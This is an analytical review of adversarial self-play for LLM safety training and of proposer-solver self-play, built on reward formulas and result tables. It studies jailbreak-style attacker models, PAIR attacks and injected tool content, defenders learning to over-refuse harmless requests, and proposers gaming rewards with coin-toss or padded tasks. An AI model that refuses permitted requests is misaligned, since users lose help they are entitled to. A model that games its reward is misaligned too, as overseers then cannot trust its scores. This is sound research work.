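All of this assumes that the judge is right and that the defender can tell what it is being asked. For a given prompt, let *h* be the chance that the judge calls it harmful, and *k* the chance that the judge calls a compliant answer harmful. Let *m* be the size of the reward for harmless answers divided by the size of the refusal reward. If the judge never calls a refusal harmful, the defender's average rewards, in units of the refusal reward, are:

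- Refusing: *m* + 2*h* − 1
- Complying: *m*(1 − 2*k*) + 1 − 2*h*

Refusing earns more when *h* is above 1/2 − *mk*/2. The table shows this threshold for several values of *m* and *k*.

| Chance that the judge calls a compliant answer harmful (*k*) | Equal rewards (*m* = 1) | *m* = 2 | *m* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.45 | 0.375 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
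| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 |

In the bottom right corner, the defender should refuse every prompt that has any chance of being labelled harmful. If *mk* is greater than 1, it should refuse even prompts that the judge always calls harmless. So if a designer makes the harmlessness reward much larger in the hope of a safer model, a judge that is sometimes too strict can be enough to bring back the defender that always refuses.

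Even with a perfect judge, the defender can learn to refuse too much if the attacker is good at making harmful requests look innocent and innocent requests look harmful. Suppose the defender can't tell the two kinds of rewritten prompt apart, and *h* is the share of them that are harmful. If it complies, its answer is harmful exactly when the prompt was, so *k* equals *h*. Refusing then earns more reward on average when *h* is above 1/(*m* + 2), which is one third for equal rewards and one seventh when *m* is 5. About half the rewritten prompts are harmful, so the defender's best response is to refuse all of them. Harmless seeds keep it from refusing everything, but it answers only the harmless prompts that arrive unchanged.

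### What the trained defenders did

The clearest evidence of this pattern comes from a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training removed, which Liu and colleagues trained in several ways. Normally, each player reasons in private before writing its prompt or answer, but one variant omitted this reasoning. The "defender only" variants trained on a fixed set of prompts with no attacker. Two variants also included imitation, in which the model learned to reproduce its own earlier answers to ordinary requests so that it would remain good at conversation.

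They then tested the models on WildJailbreak prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, some harmful and some harmless.

| Training | Harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer | Harmless prompts answered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.2% | 0.1 |
| Defender only | 69.5% | 94.4% | 24.9 |
| Self-play | 53.6% | 91.8% | 38.2 |
| Defender only, with imitation | 43.2% | 89.4% | 46.2 |
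| Self-play, with imitation (full method) | 24.0% | 80.6% | 56.6 |
| Self-play without hidden reasoning | 6.2% | 47.0% | 40.8 |

Going down the table, each model gives fewer harmful answers than the one above it, but also answers fewer harmless prompts. The ordinary Llama model shows the same trade-off across all its variants, although self-play without imitation is the second-safest there. Each improvement in safety therefore probably came partly from refusing more prompts written in this style, whatever they asked for. The last column roughly measures how well a defender separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. It would be close to 0 for a model that refused everything or answered everything. By this measure, the full method did best on both Llama models, and leaving out the hidden reasoning made the safest model worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

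The models without hidden reasoning were not refusing everything. Liu and colleagues also used XSTest, which includes 250 short, harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. The model in the last row answered 92.4 per cent of these. The ordinary Llama model trained without hidden reasoning answered 98.5 per cent, but only 52.8 per cent of the harmless prompts in jailbreak style. This is roughly what the calculation predicts for a defender that can't see through a disguise. Hidden reasoning may help by letting the model work out a prompt's real purpose, though the experiments don't test this directly. It mattered much less for the Qwen models. Without it, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model still answered 94.8 per cent of the harmless prompts in jailbreak style.

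LLM-LAT, another safety method, came much closer to a null strategy. It trains a model to withstand disturbances to its internal activations, without an attacker that writes prompts. After this training, the ordinary Llama model answered only 0.4 per cent of XSTest's harmless questions, down from 92.4 per cent, but it still answered 82.4 per cent of the harmless prompts in jailbreak style. Self-play without reasoning produced the reverse pattern, so a designer who used only one of these tests would have missed one of the failures.

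With the full method, the four models that already had safety training lost little of their willingness to answer:

| Model | Harmful answers to disguised harmful prompts | Disguised harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 99.2% → 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 99.2% → 96.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% |

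Liu and colleagues report safety improvements of up to 95 per cent. That figure appears to come from plain harmful requests to Llama, where harmful answers fell from 6.3 to 0.3 per cent. Disguised requests are a harder test, and about half of them still worked on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. PAIR, an attack that keeps revising a prompt until it succeeds, worked on that model 18.5 per cent of the time, down from 30.5 per cent. The theorem describes a defender that never gives a harmful answer, so these models had not reached its equilibrium. They still answered harmless prompts when training stopped after 200 steps, but that could change if training continued.

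### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

AdvGame, the game in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, uses separate models for the attacker and defender and drops the zero-sum payoffs. The paper argues that if the attacker earned the opposite of the defender's reward, it could win by confusing the defender into writing gibberish, which is neither a good response to a harmful request nor a helpful answer to a harmless one. The defender would then get little practice against attacks that trick it into doing harm.

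AdvGame instead gives the attacker a goal of its own for each kind of seed:

| Seed | Defender's aim | Attacker's aim |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Deflect the request | Get the defender to comply |
| Harmless | Comply with the request | Get the defender to deflect |

Deflecting means offering safe information on a related subject instead of what the user asked for. The attacker now gains nothing when the defender responds with gibberish, because gibberish is neither compliance nor deflection. The attacker has to make the defender mistake a harmful request for a harmless one, or the reverse. A defender that always deflects loses on every harmless seed, so the attacker has a reason to exploit it.

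The judge sees the seed and two answers and picks the one that better fits the aim. Paulus and colleagues chose comparisons because language models are better at picking the better of two answers than at giving each a score on a consistent scale. The judge doesn't see the attacker's prompt, so the attacker can't use the prompt to mislead it. This creates a loophole. The attacker could change the subject of a harmless seed, and the defender's helpful answer to the new question would look like a deflection of the original one. A second check therefore decides whether each prompt keeps to the seed. A prompt that does always beats one that doesn't, and the defender is neither rewarded nor penalised for its answers to prompts that fail the check. (One formula in the paper swaps the defender's two aims when it adds this check, but the algorithm has them the right way round.)

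Paulus and colleagues also argue that AdvGame has only one equilibrium because, with anchoring, the defender has exactly one best way to answer each prompt and the attacker has exactly one best response to that. If so, an always-refusing equilibrium could not exist alongside a better one. But their argument treats the defender as if it knew the seed and whether the seed was harmful, when it sees only the prompt. If prompts that look alike can come from both harmful and harmless seeds, the defender's best answer depends on how often the attacker sends prompts from each, as it did in Self-RedTeam.

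The results below are for two versions of AdvGame. One uses DPO, a common method for training a model on comparisons, and the other scores answers individually. GPT-4o judged whether answers were harmful.

| Model and training | Harmful answers to disguised harmful prompts | Disguised harmless prompts answered | XSTest harmless questions answered | Success of PAIR attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 69.6% | 100% | 82.4% | 45.0% |
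| Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 98.4% | 82.8% | 37.2% |
| AdvGame, comparisons | 8.5% | 94.4% | 81.2% | 7.2% |
| AdvGame, individual scores | 22.3% | 93.6% | 85.2% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 58.6% | 98.8% | 84.4% | 42.5% |
| Self-RedTeam | 11.5% | 72.8% | 75.6% | 23.7% |
| AdvGame, comparisons | 6.4% | 69.9% | 88.0% | 9.1% |
| AdvGame, individual scores | 1.5% | 45.6% | 80.8% | 7.6% |

On Qwen, AdvGame made the model much safer and increased over-refusal only slightly. On Llama, the AdvGame-trained model refused or deflected about three in ten of the disguised harmless prompts, slightly more than with Self-RedTeam. Another version of AdvGame, which learns from comparisons in a slightly different way, answered 78.8 per cent of them. The version that uses individual scores gave almost no harmful answers on Llama but answered fewer than half of the disguised harmless prompts.

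That last result doesn't show that individual scores cause over-refusal, because this version also used a different training algorithm, and on Qwen the two versions answered about the same number of harmless prompts. In a closer comparison on Qwen, Paulus and colleagues changed only the judge. With individual scores, the rewards during training looked better, but the model was less safe and less useful on the benchmarks. They take this as a sign that individual scores are easier to exploit, and add that a better reward model might fix the problem.

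AdvGame also preserved more of the models' general ability. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, Llama's score rose from 33.6 to 41.0 with comparisons but fell to 20.7 with individual scores and to 13.6 with Self-RedTeam. Qwen's score rose from 55.5 to 61.3, but the model lost 3.6 points on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks.

The Self-RedTeam version of Llama looks much worse here than in Liu and colleagues' own tests, where it answered 93.6 per cent of the disguised harmless prompts and 94.9 per cent of the XSTest questions. Paulus and colleagues trained their own copy from the public code and used a different judge. Either difference, or ordinary variation between training runs, could explain the gap. How much a defender over-refuses seems to depend heavily on such details.

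### Giving the defender something better than refusal

Against an attacker that sends only harmful prompts, a defender that always refuses ties with the ideal defender only because no safe answer scores higher than a refusal. A designer can also change the scoring. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan and colleagues, 2026) adds a third model, an evaluator, which learns to tell unsafe answers, simple refusals and useful guidance apart. Useful guidance for someone who asks how to get revenge on a colleague might be advice on handling the dispute. If guidance earns more than a refusal, always refusing isn't a best response even to this attacker. The paper reports safety gains of 10 to 30 per cent with no loss of reasoning ability.

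But this can replace one degenerate equilibrium with another. AdvGame's judge also ranks a good deflection above a bare refusal. A defender that deflected every request would do as well as the ideal one against an attacker that sent only harmful prompts. The defender would change its wording to suit the subject but still treat a request for a bread recipe as dangerous. The designer would still need harmless prompts to tell the two defenders apart.

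*GPT-Red* discourages defenders from refusing everything by attaching a legitimate task to every attack. The attacker controls part of a file, web page, email or tool output that the defender has to use, and tries to make the defender do something it shouldn't. The defender is rewarded for resisting the attack while still completing the task. A defender that refuses everything completes no tasks, so it earns no reward even if every prompt contains an attack. This works when the attack comes from a third party and the user wants something harmless. When the user is the attacker and the whole request is harmful, there is no legitimate task, so the designer has to supply harmless prompts separately.

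## One model playing both attacker and defender

A defender can also look safe because its attacker is weak. This is a particular risk in Self-RedTeam, where Liu and colleagues train one network to play both roles. Every update that makes the network a better defender also changes the attacker. La Malfa and colleagues argue that the two roles' updates conflict, which leaves the defender facing attacks too weak to expose its faults.

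### Two updates to the same weights

Training moves a network's weights along a gradient, the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. Suppose the attacker writes a prompt, the defender answers it, and the defender earns *r* while the attacker earns −*r*. Each role learns from the text it wrote:

- Defender's gradient: *D* = average of *r* × ∇log P(answer | prompt)
- Attacker's gradient: *A* = average of −*r* × ∇log P(prompt)

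Here ∇log P is the direction in which the weights must move to make that text more likely. Because the roles share weights, training adds the two gradients together:

- *D* + *A* = average of *r* × [∇log P(answer | prompt) − ∇log P(prompt)]

If the defender resists an attack and earns a positive reward *r*, the first term makes its answer more likely and the second makes the attacker's prompt less likely. If the attack succeeds, *r* is negative, so the harmful answer becomes less likely and the prompt that produced it becomes more likely.

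(La Malfa and colleagues define both objectives over the whole exchange, which would make the two gradients cancel exactly. Their formula holds only if each role learns just from its own text, as it does in Self-RedTeam.)

A designer would want each of these changes even if the attacker and defender were separate models. An attacker should drop prompts that fail and repeat those that work. But when one model plays both roles, the same weights may serve both. For example, weights that help the model devise harmful requests may also help it answer them, so training the defender to stop answering could make the attacker worse at writing them.

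### Why the game's own score can't reveal the problem

La Malfa and colleagues express this interference as the inner product of the two gradients, *A*·*D*, which is negative when the gradients conflict. They calculate how a defender update changes the attacker's expected reward. But in a zero-sum game, any improvement in the defender lowers the attacker's reward, even if they share no weights. To isolate the effect of sharing weights, we have to measure each role against a fixed opponent.

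La Malfa and colleagues don't do this calculation, but it follows from their gradients. After one small combined update, the changes are as follows, each multiplied by the learning rate:

- Defender's gain against the old attacker: |*D*|² + *A*·*D*
- Attacker's gain against the old defender: |*A*|² + *A*·*D*
- Change in the defender's score when the updated roles play each other: |*D*|² − |*A*|²

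With separate weights, the *A*·*D* terms disappear from the first two lines, but the third line stays the same.

Suppose a network has only two weights, with *D* = (1, 0) and *A* = (−0.5, 0.5). Then *A*·*D* is −0.5, and an update for the defender alone would make the attacker 0.5 worse against the old defender. The combined update gives:

| | Separate weights | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's gain against the old attacker | 1 | 0.5 |
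| Attacker's gain against the old defender | 0.5 | 0 |
| Change in the defender's score in the game | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With shared weights, the attacker doesn't improve, and the defender improves half as much as it would with separate weights. The defender's score in the game still rises by the same amount in both cases, so a designer who watched only that score would not notice the difference. Testing each role against outside opponents would reveal it.

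Sharing a model can also help. If the two roles' gradients point in similar directions, *A*·*D* is positive and both roles learn faster than they would in separate models. This could happen if both roles need to get better at working out what a prompt is really asking for.

### Self-consistency, collusion and equilibrium

La Malfa and colleagues worry about an outcome they call self-consistency, in which the network's attacks and defences fit each other but the attacks put little pressure on the defender. The defender then scores highly because its own attacker is limited, and the score is weak evidence of how it would fare against anyone else's attacker.

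Under self-consistency, the attacker's reward still favours strong attacks, but updates for the defender keep undoing what the attacker has learned. This differs from deliberate collusion, in which the attacker would hold back to help the defender. The attacker loses whatever the defender gains, so the payoffs give it no reason to collude.

At an equilibrium between independent players, the attacker's gradient *A* and the defender's gradient *D* are both zero. Training with shared weights can also stall where *A* = −*D*, because the two gradients cancel. Each role could still improve there if it could change alone. A designer could check for this by freezing one copy of the network as the defender and training another only as an attacker to see whether it improves.

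La Malfa and colleagues go further and say that the shared network converges to a "stagnant middle ground", but they don't prove it. They analyze a single small update and ignore effects that depend on the square of the learning rate, so we can't infer from their analysis where hundreds of updates lead. They also don't measure *A*·*D* in a real network, so we don't know how often or how badly the gradients conflict.

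Their notation also leaves out the instructions that tell the network which role to play. A large network could use those instructions to keep two quite different behaviours from interfering much with each other. Kirchner and colleagues' helpful and sneaky provers, for instance, shared weights but still developed styles that another model could easily distinguish. Sharing weights makes interference possible, but the amount probably depends on the network's size and training.

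Liu and colleagues found that one network had difficulty learning from opposite rewards. They therefore normalised the rewards separately for each role, so that attacks are compared only with other attacks and answers only with other answers, a step they describe as critical. This keeps one role's rewards from dominating the other's, but an update for one role can still change how the network behaves in the other.

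### Separate adapters on a frozen model

La Malfa and colleagues propose a remedy called Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS). They freeze the original model and give each role its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the model's behaviour. The adapters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a standard method that represents the change to a large matrix as the product of two thin ones. For a 2,000-by-2,000 matrix, ordinary training can change 4 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16 has 64,000.

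Training one role now changes only that role's adapter, so the attacker and defender influence each other only through the prompts and answers they exchange. The adapters add about 1 to 3 per cent to the size of the model, and training them takes far fewer computing resources than training two full models. Training the adapters for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model took about five hours on three GPUs.

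To compare the attackers, La Malfa and colleagues gave each one 100 harmful requests to rewrite and had GPT-5.4 judge whether the defender's answers gave substantial harmful help. They tested the attackers on the original Qwen models, then on the defenders trained by the rival method. The success rates were:

| Attacker | Defender | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adapters | Original model | 35% | 24% |
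| Shared weights | Original model | 18% | 9% |
| Separate adapters | Shared weights | 17% | 18% |
| Shared weights | Separate adapters | 6% | 6% |

The first two rows are the best evidence that Self-RedTeam's attackers were weaker, because the defender is the same in both. With 100 requests, each rate could be off by as much as nine points, but gaps of 15 and 17 points are unlikely to be sampling error.

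The attacker and the defender both change between the last two rows, so the rows don't support La Malfa and colleagues' conclusion that the shared-weight defender is much more permissive. A stronger attacker could account for the whole difference. Testing every attacker against every defender would settle the question.

Some of the 3B gap also has a simpler cause. According to GPT-5.4's analysis of the transcripts, the 3B attacker with shared weights often wrote comments about how to improve the prompt instead of writing an attack. The 7B attacker usually wrote coherent prompts, but they were short and poorly disguised, so its lower success rate is better evidence of weak attacks than the 3B attacker's.

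The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of sharing, because Self-RedTeam updates all the model's weights while ABS updates only small adapters. That difference alone could matter for a small model. On five reasoning tests, Self-RedTeam lowered the 3B model's average accuracy from 74.5 to 67.1 per cent, while ABS left it at 73.8. The same general damage may have weakened the attacker. Training one adapter for both roles would show how much of the gap comes from sharing, but La Malfa and colleagues don't report such a test.

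### A smaller advantage in larger models

The advantage of separate adapters on standard safety tests disappeared as the models grew. This table's middle columns show how often disguised harmful prompts got a harmful answer. The last column shows on how many of seven measures of resistance to harmful prompts ABS beat Self-RedTeam.

| Model | Original | Self-RedTeam | ABS | Measures on which ABS did better |
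|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 94.9% | 88.5% | 72.1% | 7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.7% | 72.6% | 75.6% | 3, with one tie |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 84.5% | 66.1% | 70.6% | 2 |

All the models answered at least 98 per cent of the disguised harmless prompts, so over-refusal doesn't explain these differences. The pattern could appear because larger networks are better at keeping the two roles apart, but also because full training harmed small models most or because small adapters limited what the largest model could learn.

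Self-RedTeam looks much weaker here than in other evaluations. For the 7B model, the same kind of test gave:

| Evaluation | Original | Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|
| La Malfa and colleagues | 89.7% | 72.6% |
| Liu and colleagues | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| *MAGIC* | 70.1% | 44.2% |
| Paulus and colleagues | 69.6% | 41.1% |

The evaluations used different judges and settings, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But Self-RedTeam lowered the rate by 17 points in the first evaluation and by 26 to 38 points in the others, so ABS might have a smaller advantage, or none, under another evaluation.

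A rank-32 adapter for a 7B model worked well after 50 steps but had collapsed by step 100, when it answered only 3.2 per cent of XSTest's harmless questions. In a typical collapse, the model produced a string of exclamation marks. On two of the safety tests, the automatic scoring counted every attack on the collapsed model as successful, even though this output was harmless. La Malfa and colleagues used a rank-16 adapter for their main 7B results and say that larger models need careful tuning to avoid collapse.

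### The case for sharing weights

Liu and colleagues found that self-play made attacks more varied, which seems to contradict the idea that sharing weakens the attacker. Self-RedTeam's attacks were 17.8 per cent more diverse in meaning than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. When GPT-4o sorted the attacks by tactic, a single tactic accounted for 86.3 per cent of those from the attacker with a fixed opponent, while none accounted for more than 30 per cent of the self-play attacks. The effective number of tactics, which accounts for how evenly each attacker used them, was 4.6 for self-play and 1.9 for the other attacker.

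The self-play attacks also had higher perplexity under the original model, 24.7 compared with 8.6 for the others. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a given model. Liu and colleagues take the difference as evidence of new strategies, although clumsy writing can raise perplexity too.

These results show the value of an opponent that adapts, since the attacker has to find a new tactic once the defender learns to resist the old one. But the comparison doesn't test whether sharing weights helps or hurts, because the control had a fixed defender instead of a separate one that also learned. La Malfa and colleagues come closer to testing this. Their separate attackers used somewhat more varied wording at all three model sizes, but there was no consistent difference in the variety of meanings. An attacker can also fail in many different ways, so diversity doesn't measure its strength.

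Sharing weights also saves memory. Self-RedTeam needs no more GPU memory than training a defender alone on fixed prompts, but it takes 44 to 48 per cent longer because the network has to generate new attacks during training.

Liu and colleagues also noticed that an attacker sharing weights with the defender sometimes refused to attack. An early version of their paper describes eight training runs of a Llama model whose safety training they had removed. In one run, after about 200 steps, the attacker occasionally refused to rewrite prompts (less than 10 per cent of the time), including a harmless history question. They call this an "inherent safety feature" that arises from sharing weights.

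Someone deploying the model may welcome its refusal to attack. Liu and colleagues warn that people could misuse the attacker role, and they suggest instructing the finished model to refuse requests that resemble its attack instructions. A model that already refuses them would be harder to misuse. During training, however, a refusal to attack teaches the defender nothing about real attacks. It is also the clearest sign in their experiments that what the model learns as defender can change how it behaves as attacker.

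That run's defender wasn't unusually safe, either. It gave harmful answers to 26.2 per cent of disguised harmful prompts, compared with an average of 24.0 per cent across the eight runs.

### Training separate models

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* argues for keeping the attacker and defender fully separate. It warns that shared weights could mix up the two roles' goals, narrow the search for attacks, and produce either a defender that refuses everything or an attacker that is "too safe". Its claim that a model able to write harmful attacks must be unsafe as a defender is too strong, since a network can follow different instructions in each role. But a shared network still has its attacking skill when deployed, and someone might find a way to elicit it. With separate models or adapters, the developer can deploy only the defender.

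AdvGame, the method that paper proposes, made the 7B Qwen model much safer than Self-RedTeam did. But it also used different rewards, a different judge and a different training algorithm, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the attacker and defender.

*MAGIC* uses rewards similar to Self-RedTeam's but alternates between training two models, freezing one while it updates the other. An ordinary Llama model often refuses to rewrite harmful requests, so *MAGIC* first trains the attacker on examples of 20 rewriting strategies, with reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. During the game, the attacker learned to combine strategies in ways not shown in the examples, such as pairing role-play with translation.

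On disguised prompts, MAGIC's evaluation gave these results:

| Model and training | Harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 70.1% | 99.2% |
| Self-RedTeam | 44.2% | 98.0% |
| MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, original | 58.3% | 100% |
| Self-RedTeam | 40.2% | 99.2% |
| MAGIC | 7.6% | 94.4% |

Here MAGIC, which uses separate models, had a larger advantage at 14B than at 7B, the opposite of what La Malfa and colleagues found. Using separate models may not be the reason, since MAGIC also gave its attacker a head start. The Qwen3Guard classifier also both supplied the training rewards and judged the results, which may have favoured MAGIC over a model trained with a different classifier.

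The paper also tested simpler versions of MAGIC on the 7B model:

| Training | Disguised harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer | Disguised harmless prompts answered | XSTest harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Prepared attacker, then frozen | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Attacker without preparation | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| Full method | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

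The full method gave the most harmful answers of the four. Training against an attacker that kept learning, rather than a frozen one, mainly made the defender less likely to refuse harmless requests. A defender trained against a weak attacker can therefore do well on tests of harmful prompts but refuse too many harmless ones. None of the four versions shares weights between the roles, so comparing them doesn't measure the effect of separating the roles.

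The researchers also matched attackers and defenders from different stages of training on 320 harmful prompts. The attacker improved early on, then the defender caught up and the results levelled off. *MAGIC* describes this as an equilibrium, but results can also level off because the attacker has stopped learning. The defender still had weaknesses. In a separate test with multi-turn conversations, at least one of ten attack strategies worked for 85.4 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 89.9 per cent for Self-RedTeam.

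*TriPlay-RL* trains its attacker, defender and evaluator in turn. It rewards the attacker for variety as well as success, which should discourage the attacker from relying on one tactic. A separate judge checks that each attack keeps the meaning of the original request. If all three roles shared weights, an update during the defender's turn would still change the attacker and the evaluator, so training in turn wouldn't be enough to prevent interference.

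## Self-play that invents tasks that are too easy or impossible

Self-RedTeam's attacker starts from a public collection of requests. In other self-play games, the model also invents the tasks. A proposer writes a task, a solver attempts it several times, and training updates both. The designer hopes the proposer will find tasks slightly beyond what the solver can reliably do, so that the solver keeps improving without new human data. The game is degenerate if the proposer writes the same kind of task regardless of what the solver can do.

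Most of these games train capabilities such as mathematics, programming and general reasoning. Of the games below, only Language Self-Play trains a model on human preferences and so serves alignment directly. But the payoffs cause the same problems in both kinds of game, and most of the evidence comes from the capability games.

### What each payoff leads to

Let *s* be the solve rate, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. If the proposer's reward is *s*, the proposer does best by asking an easy question such as "What is 1 + 1?", and the solver does best by answering 2. Neither gains by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium. If the proposer's reward is 1 − *s*, the proposer does best by asking for something impossible, such as the largest prime number. The solver then gets no reward whatever it answers, so this is also an equilibrium.

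The solver learns nothing from tasks that are too easy or impossible, because GRPO and similar methods provide no training signal when every attempt at a task earns the same reward.

The usual correction is to pay nothing at the two extremes. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use this reward:

- Proposer's reward = 0 if *s* is 0 or 1, and 1 − *s* otherwise

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use one that peaks in the middle:

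- Proposer's reward = 1 − 2|*p* − 1/2|

Here *p* is the share of the solver's answers that match its most common answer. R-Zero has no outside source of correct answers, so it uses *p* in place of the solve rate. The table treats the two as equal.

| Proposer's reward | *s* = 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver's success | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Solver's failure | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
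| Absolute Zero | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Absolute Zero, average when the solver makes eight attempts | 0 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues' reward formula gives the highest reward for tasks that the solver almost never solves, although they say it favours moderate difficulty. Sampling weakens this incentive because the proposer gets nothing if every attempt fails. With eight attempts at a task whose true solve rate is 10 per cent, that happens 43 per cent of the time. The proposer therefore maximises its expected reward by writing tasks that the solver gets right about 26 per cent of the time. With 64 attempts, that figure falls to about 6 per cent, so measuring difficulty more precisely would push the proposer towards harder tasks.

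### Tasks that earn the reward but teach nothing

Suppose the proposer writes, "I have just tossed a coin. Was it heads or tails?" The solver is right half the time, so the task earns 0.5 under Absolute Zero's formula and the maximum of 1 under R-Zero's. But the solver can't learn to do better. Any question that omits information the solver needs can have the same effect.

Absolute Zero's tasks are about Python programs, such as predicting a program's output or finding an input that produces a given output. To exclude programs with random output, the system runs each one twice and rejects it if the outputs differ. However, a program that prints one of two values at random will pass this check half the time. Five runs would reduce that to one time in 16.

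Both rewards also allow the proposer to repeat questions, since they depend only on how often the solver succeeds. R-Zero groups similar questions within a batch and subtracts each group's share of the batch from its members' rewards. If 32 of 128 questions are near-copies of one another, each loses 0.25. Removing this penalty lowered the average maths score from 49.1 to 45.8. The penalty compares only wording, and only within a batch, so a proposer could avoid it by rephrasing a problem or repeating it in a later batch.

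Absolute Zero shows the proposer some of its earlier tasks and asks for something different. Without those examples, the average score across code and maths fell from 46.8 to 43.8. Zhao and colleagues also tried rewarding diversity directly, which made no significant difference. In another experiment, they required new programs to build on earlier ones, expecting the tasks to become harder. The proposer often returned the earlier program's output unchanged, which met the requirement without adding difficulty.

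Tasks can also become difficult in a useless way. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean. The proposer wrote easier problems related to the theorems that the solver had not yet proved in a set of 3,323. Its reward for each problem was 1 − *s*, where *s* is the solver's success rate, but it earned nothing for problems that the solver never solved or for the easiest 30 per cent of each batch. Lean checked every proof, so the solver could not earn reward for a wrong one. But late in a long run, over 80 per cent of the proposer's problems had conclusions that joined statements with "or", compared with under 10 per cent of the original theorems, and the average conclusion was nearly ten times as long. The solver solved more of these problems than before, but they didn't help it prove more of the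 original theorems.

Bailey and colleagues' remedy is a Guide, a frozen copy of the starting model that scores each problem for clarity and relevance to its target theorem. They multiply the proposer's reward by that score. From the training curves, they estimate that the solver would eventually prove 67.1 per cent of the theorems with the Guide and 65.5 per cent without it. The difference is small, since estimates from random halves of the data varied by 1.1 points. They based the Guide's instructions on flaws they noticed in problems from a long trial run, so a proposer might still produce problems with flaws they had not seen.

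The link to unsolved theorems seems to matter more. With neither the link nor the Guide, the solver did no better than under ordinary reinforcement learning on the theorems alone.

The solver can also leave the proposer with nothing to learn from. In one version, the solver's answers became almost identical across attempts, so nearly every solve rate was 0 or 1 and the proposer earned no reward. Changing the solver's training objective prevented this.

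### Leaving the proposer untrained

A designer can avoid bad incentives for the proposer by not training it. In Absolute Zero, this lowered the average score only from 46.8 to 45.4. The original model had scored 39.8, so most of the gain came from training the solver. Training the proposer mattered more in R-Zero, where it raised the 4-billion-parameter model's maths score from 45.0 to 49.9.

Bailey and colleagues found that a frozen proposer did worse than a trained one, even when the trained one had no Guide and wrote convoluted problems. The solver quickly mastered the kinds of problem the frozen proposer could write. An untrained proposer may therefore be adequate only for short runs.

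Several papers keep training the proposer but change its reward. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) argues that R-Zero's reward measures only how uncertain the solver is, not whether a task would improve it. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards the proposer according to how its task changes the solver, which is closer to what the designer wants. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) rewards tasks on which several solvers disagree, though solvers might also disagree on tasks with random answers, such as predicting a coin toss.

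### When the solver's most common answer counts as correct

R-Zero uses the solver's most common answer both to compute the proposer's reward and to train the solver. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 15, but five of the solver's ten answers are 12 and the others are all different and wrong. The true solve rate is 0, but *p* is 0.5, so the proposer gets the maximum reward. Training then makes the solver more likely to answer 12.

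This creates another degenerate equilibrium. If the solver answers 0 to every question, it earns full reward and the proposer earns nothing whatever it writes, so neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. Rahman and colleagues saw the science model collapse in this way. It correctly calculated that a sucrose solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose and found the right formula for the speed of a wheel, but gave 0 as its final answer to both questions.

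R-Zero gets some protection by training the solver only on questions where three to seven of its ten answers match the most common one. If the solver always gave the same answer, no questions would pass this filter. The filter also removes questions whose answers are too scattered for the most common one to mean much. Without the filter, the average score on general reasoning fell from 31.2 to 26.7.

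But the filter also discards questions on which the solver nearly always agrees with itself, where its most common answer is usually more reliable. The proposer's reward favours uncertain questions too. As the questions became harder, the labels became less accurate. Huang and colleagues had Gemini check the labels for the 4-billion-parameter model, both with separate networks for the two roles and with one shared network:

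| Solver training steps | Correct labels, separate | Maths score, separate | Correct labels, shared | Maths score, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 71.0% | 48.1 | 63.4% | 47.3 |
| 30 | 56.2% | 48.4 | 46.6% | 47.0 |
| 45 | 48.8% | 49.1 | 32.6% | 45.6 |
| 60 | 42.2% | 46.5 | 33.8% | 43.9 |

A separate check of 200 questions from each of the first three rounds treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. Label accuracy fell from 79 per cent in the first round to 69 in the second and 63 in the third. The figures depend on the judge and the sample, but both checks show a steep decline.

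With separate networks, the model kept improving until about half its labels were wrong. Wilson and colleagues suggest a possible reason: each training update combines many questions, and a question's own label accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's answer to it. For 76 questions whose majority answer was wrong, they calculated that an update based on majority votes would still make the correct answer more likely on 82 per cent.

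However, their questions came from an existing dataset. R-Zero's proposer chooses the questions, so it could learn to favour a type on which the solver keeps making the same mistake. Shared errors like these do the most damage to training.

Wrong labels don't fully explain the eventual decline either. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to get worse when about 71 per cent of its labels were still correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that training a model only on its own output also makes that output less varied or amplifies the model's biases.

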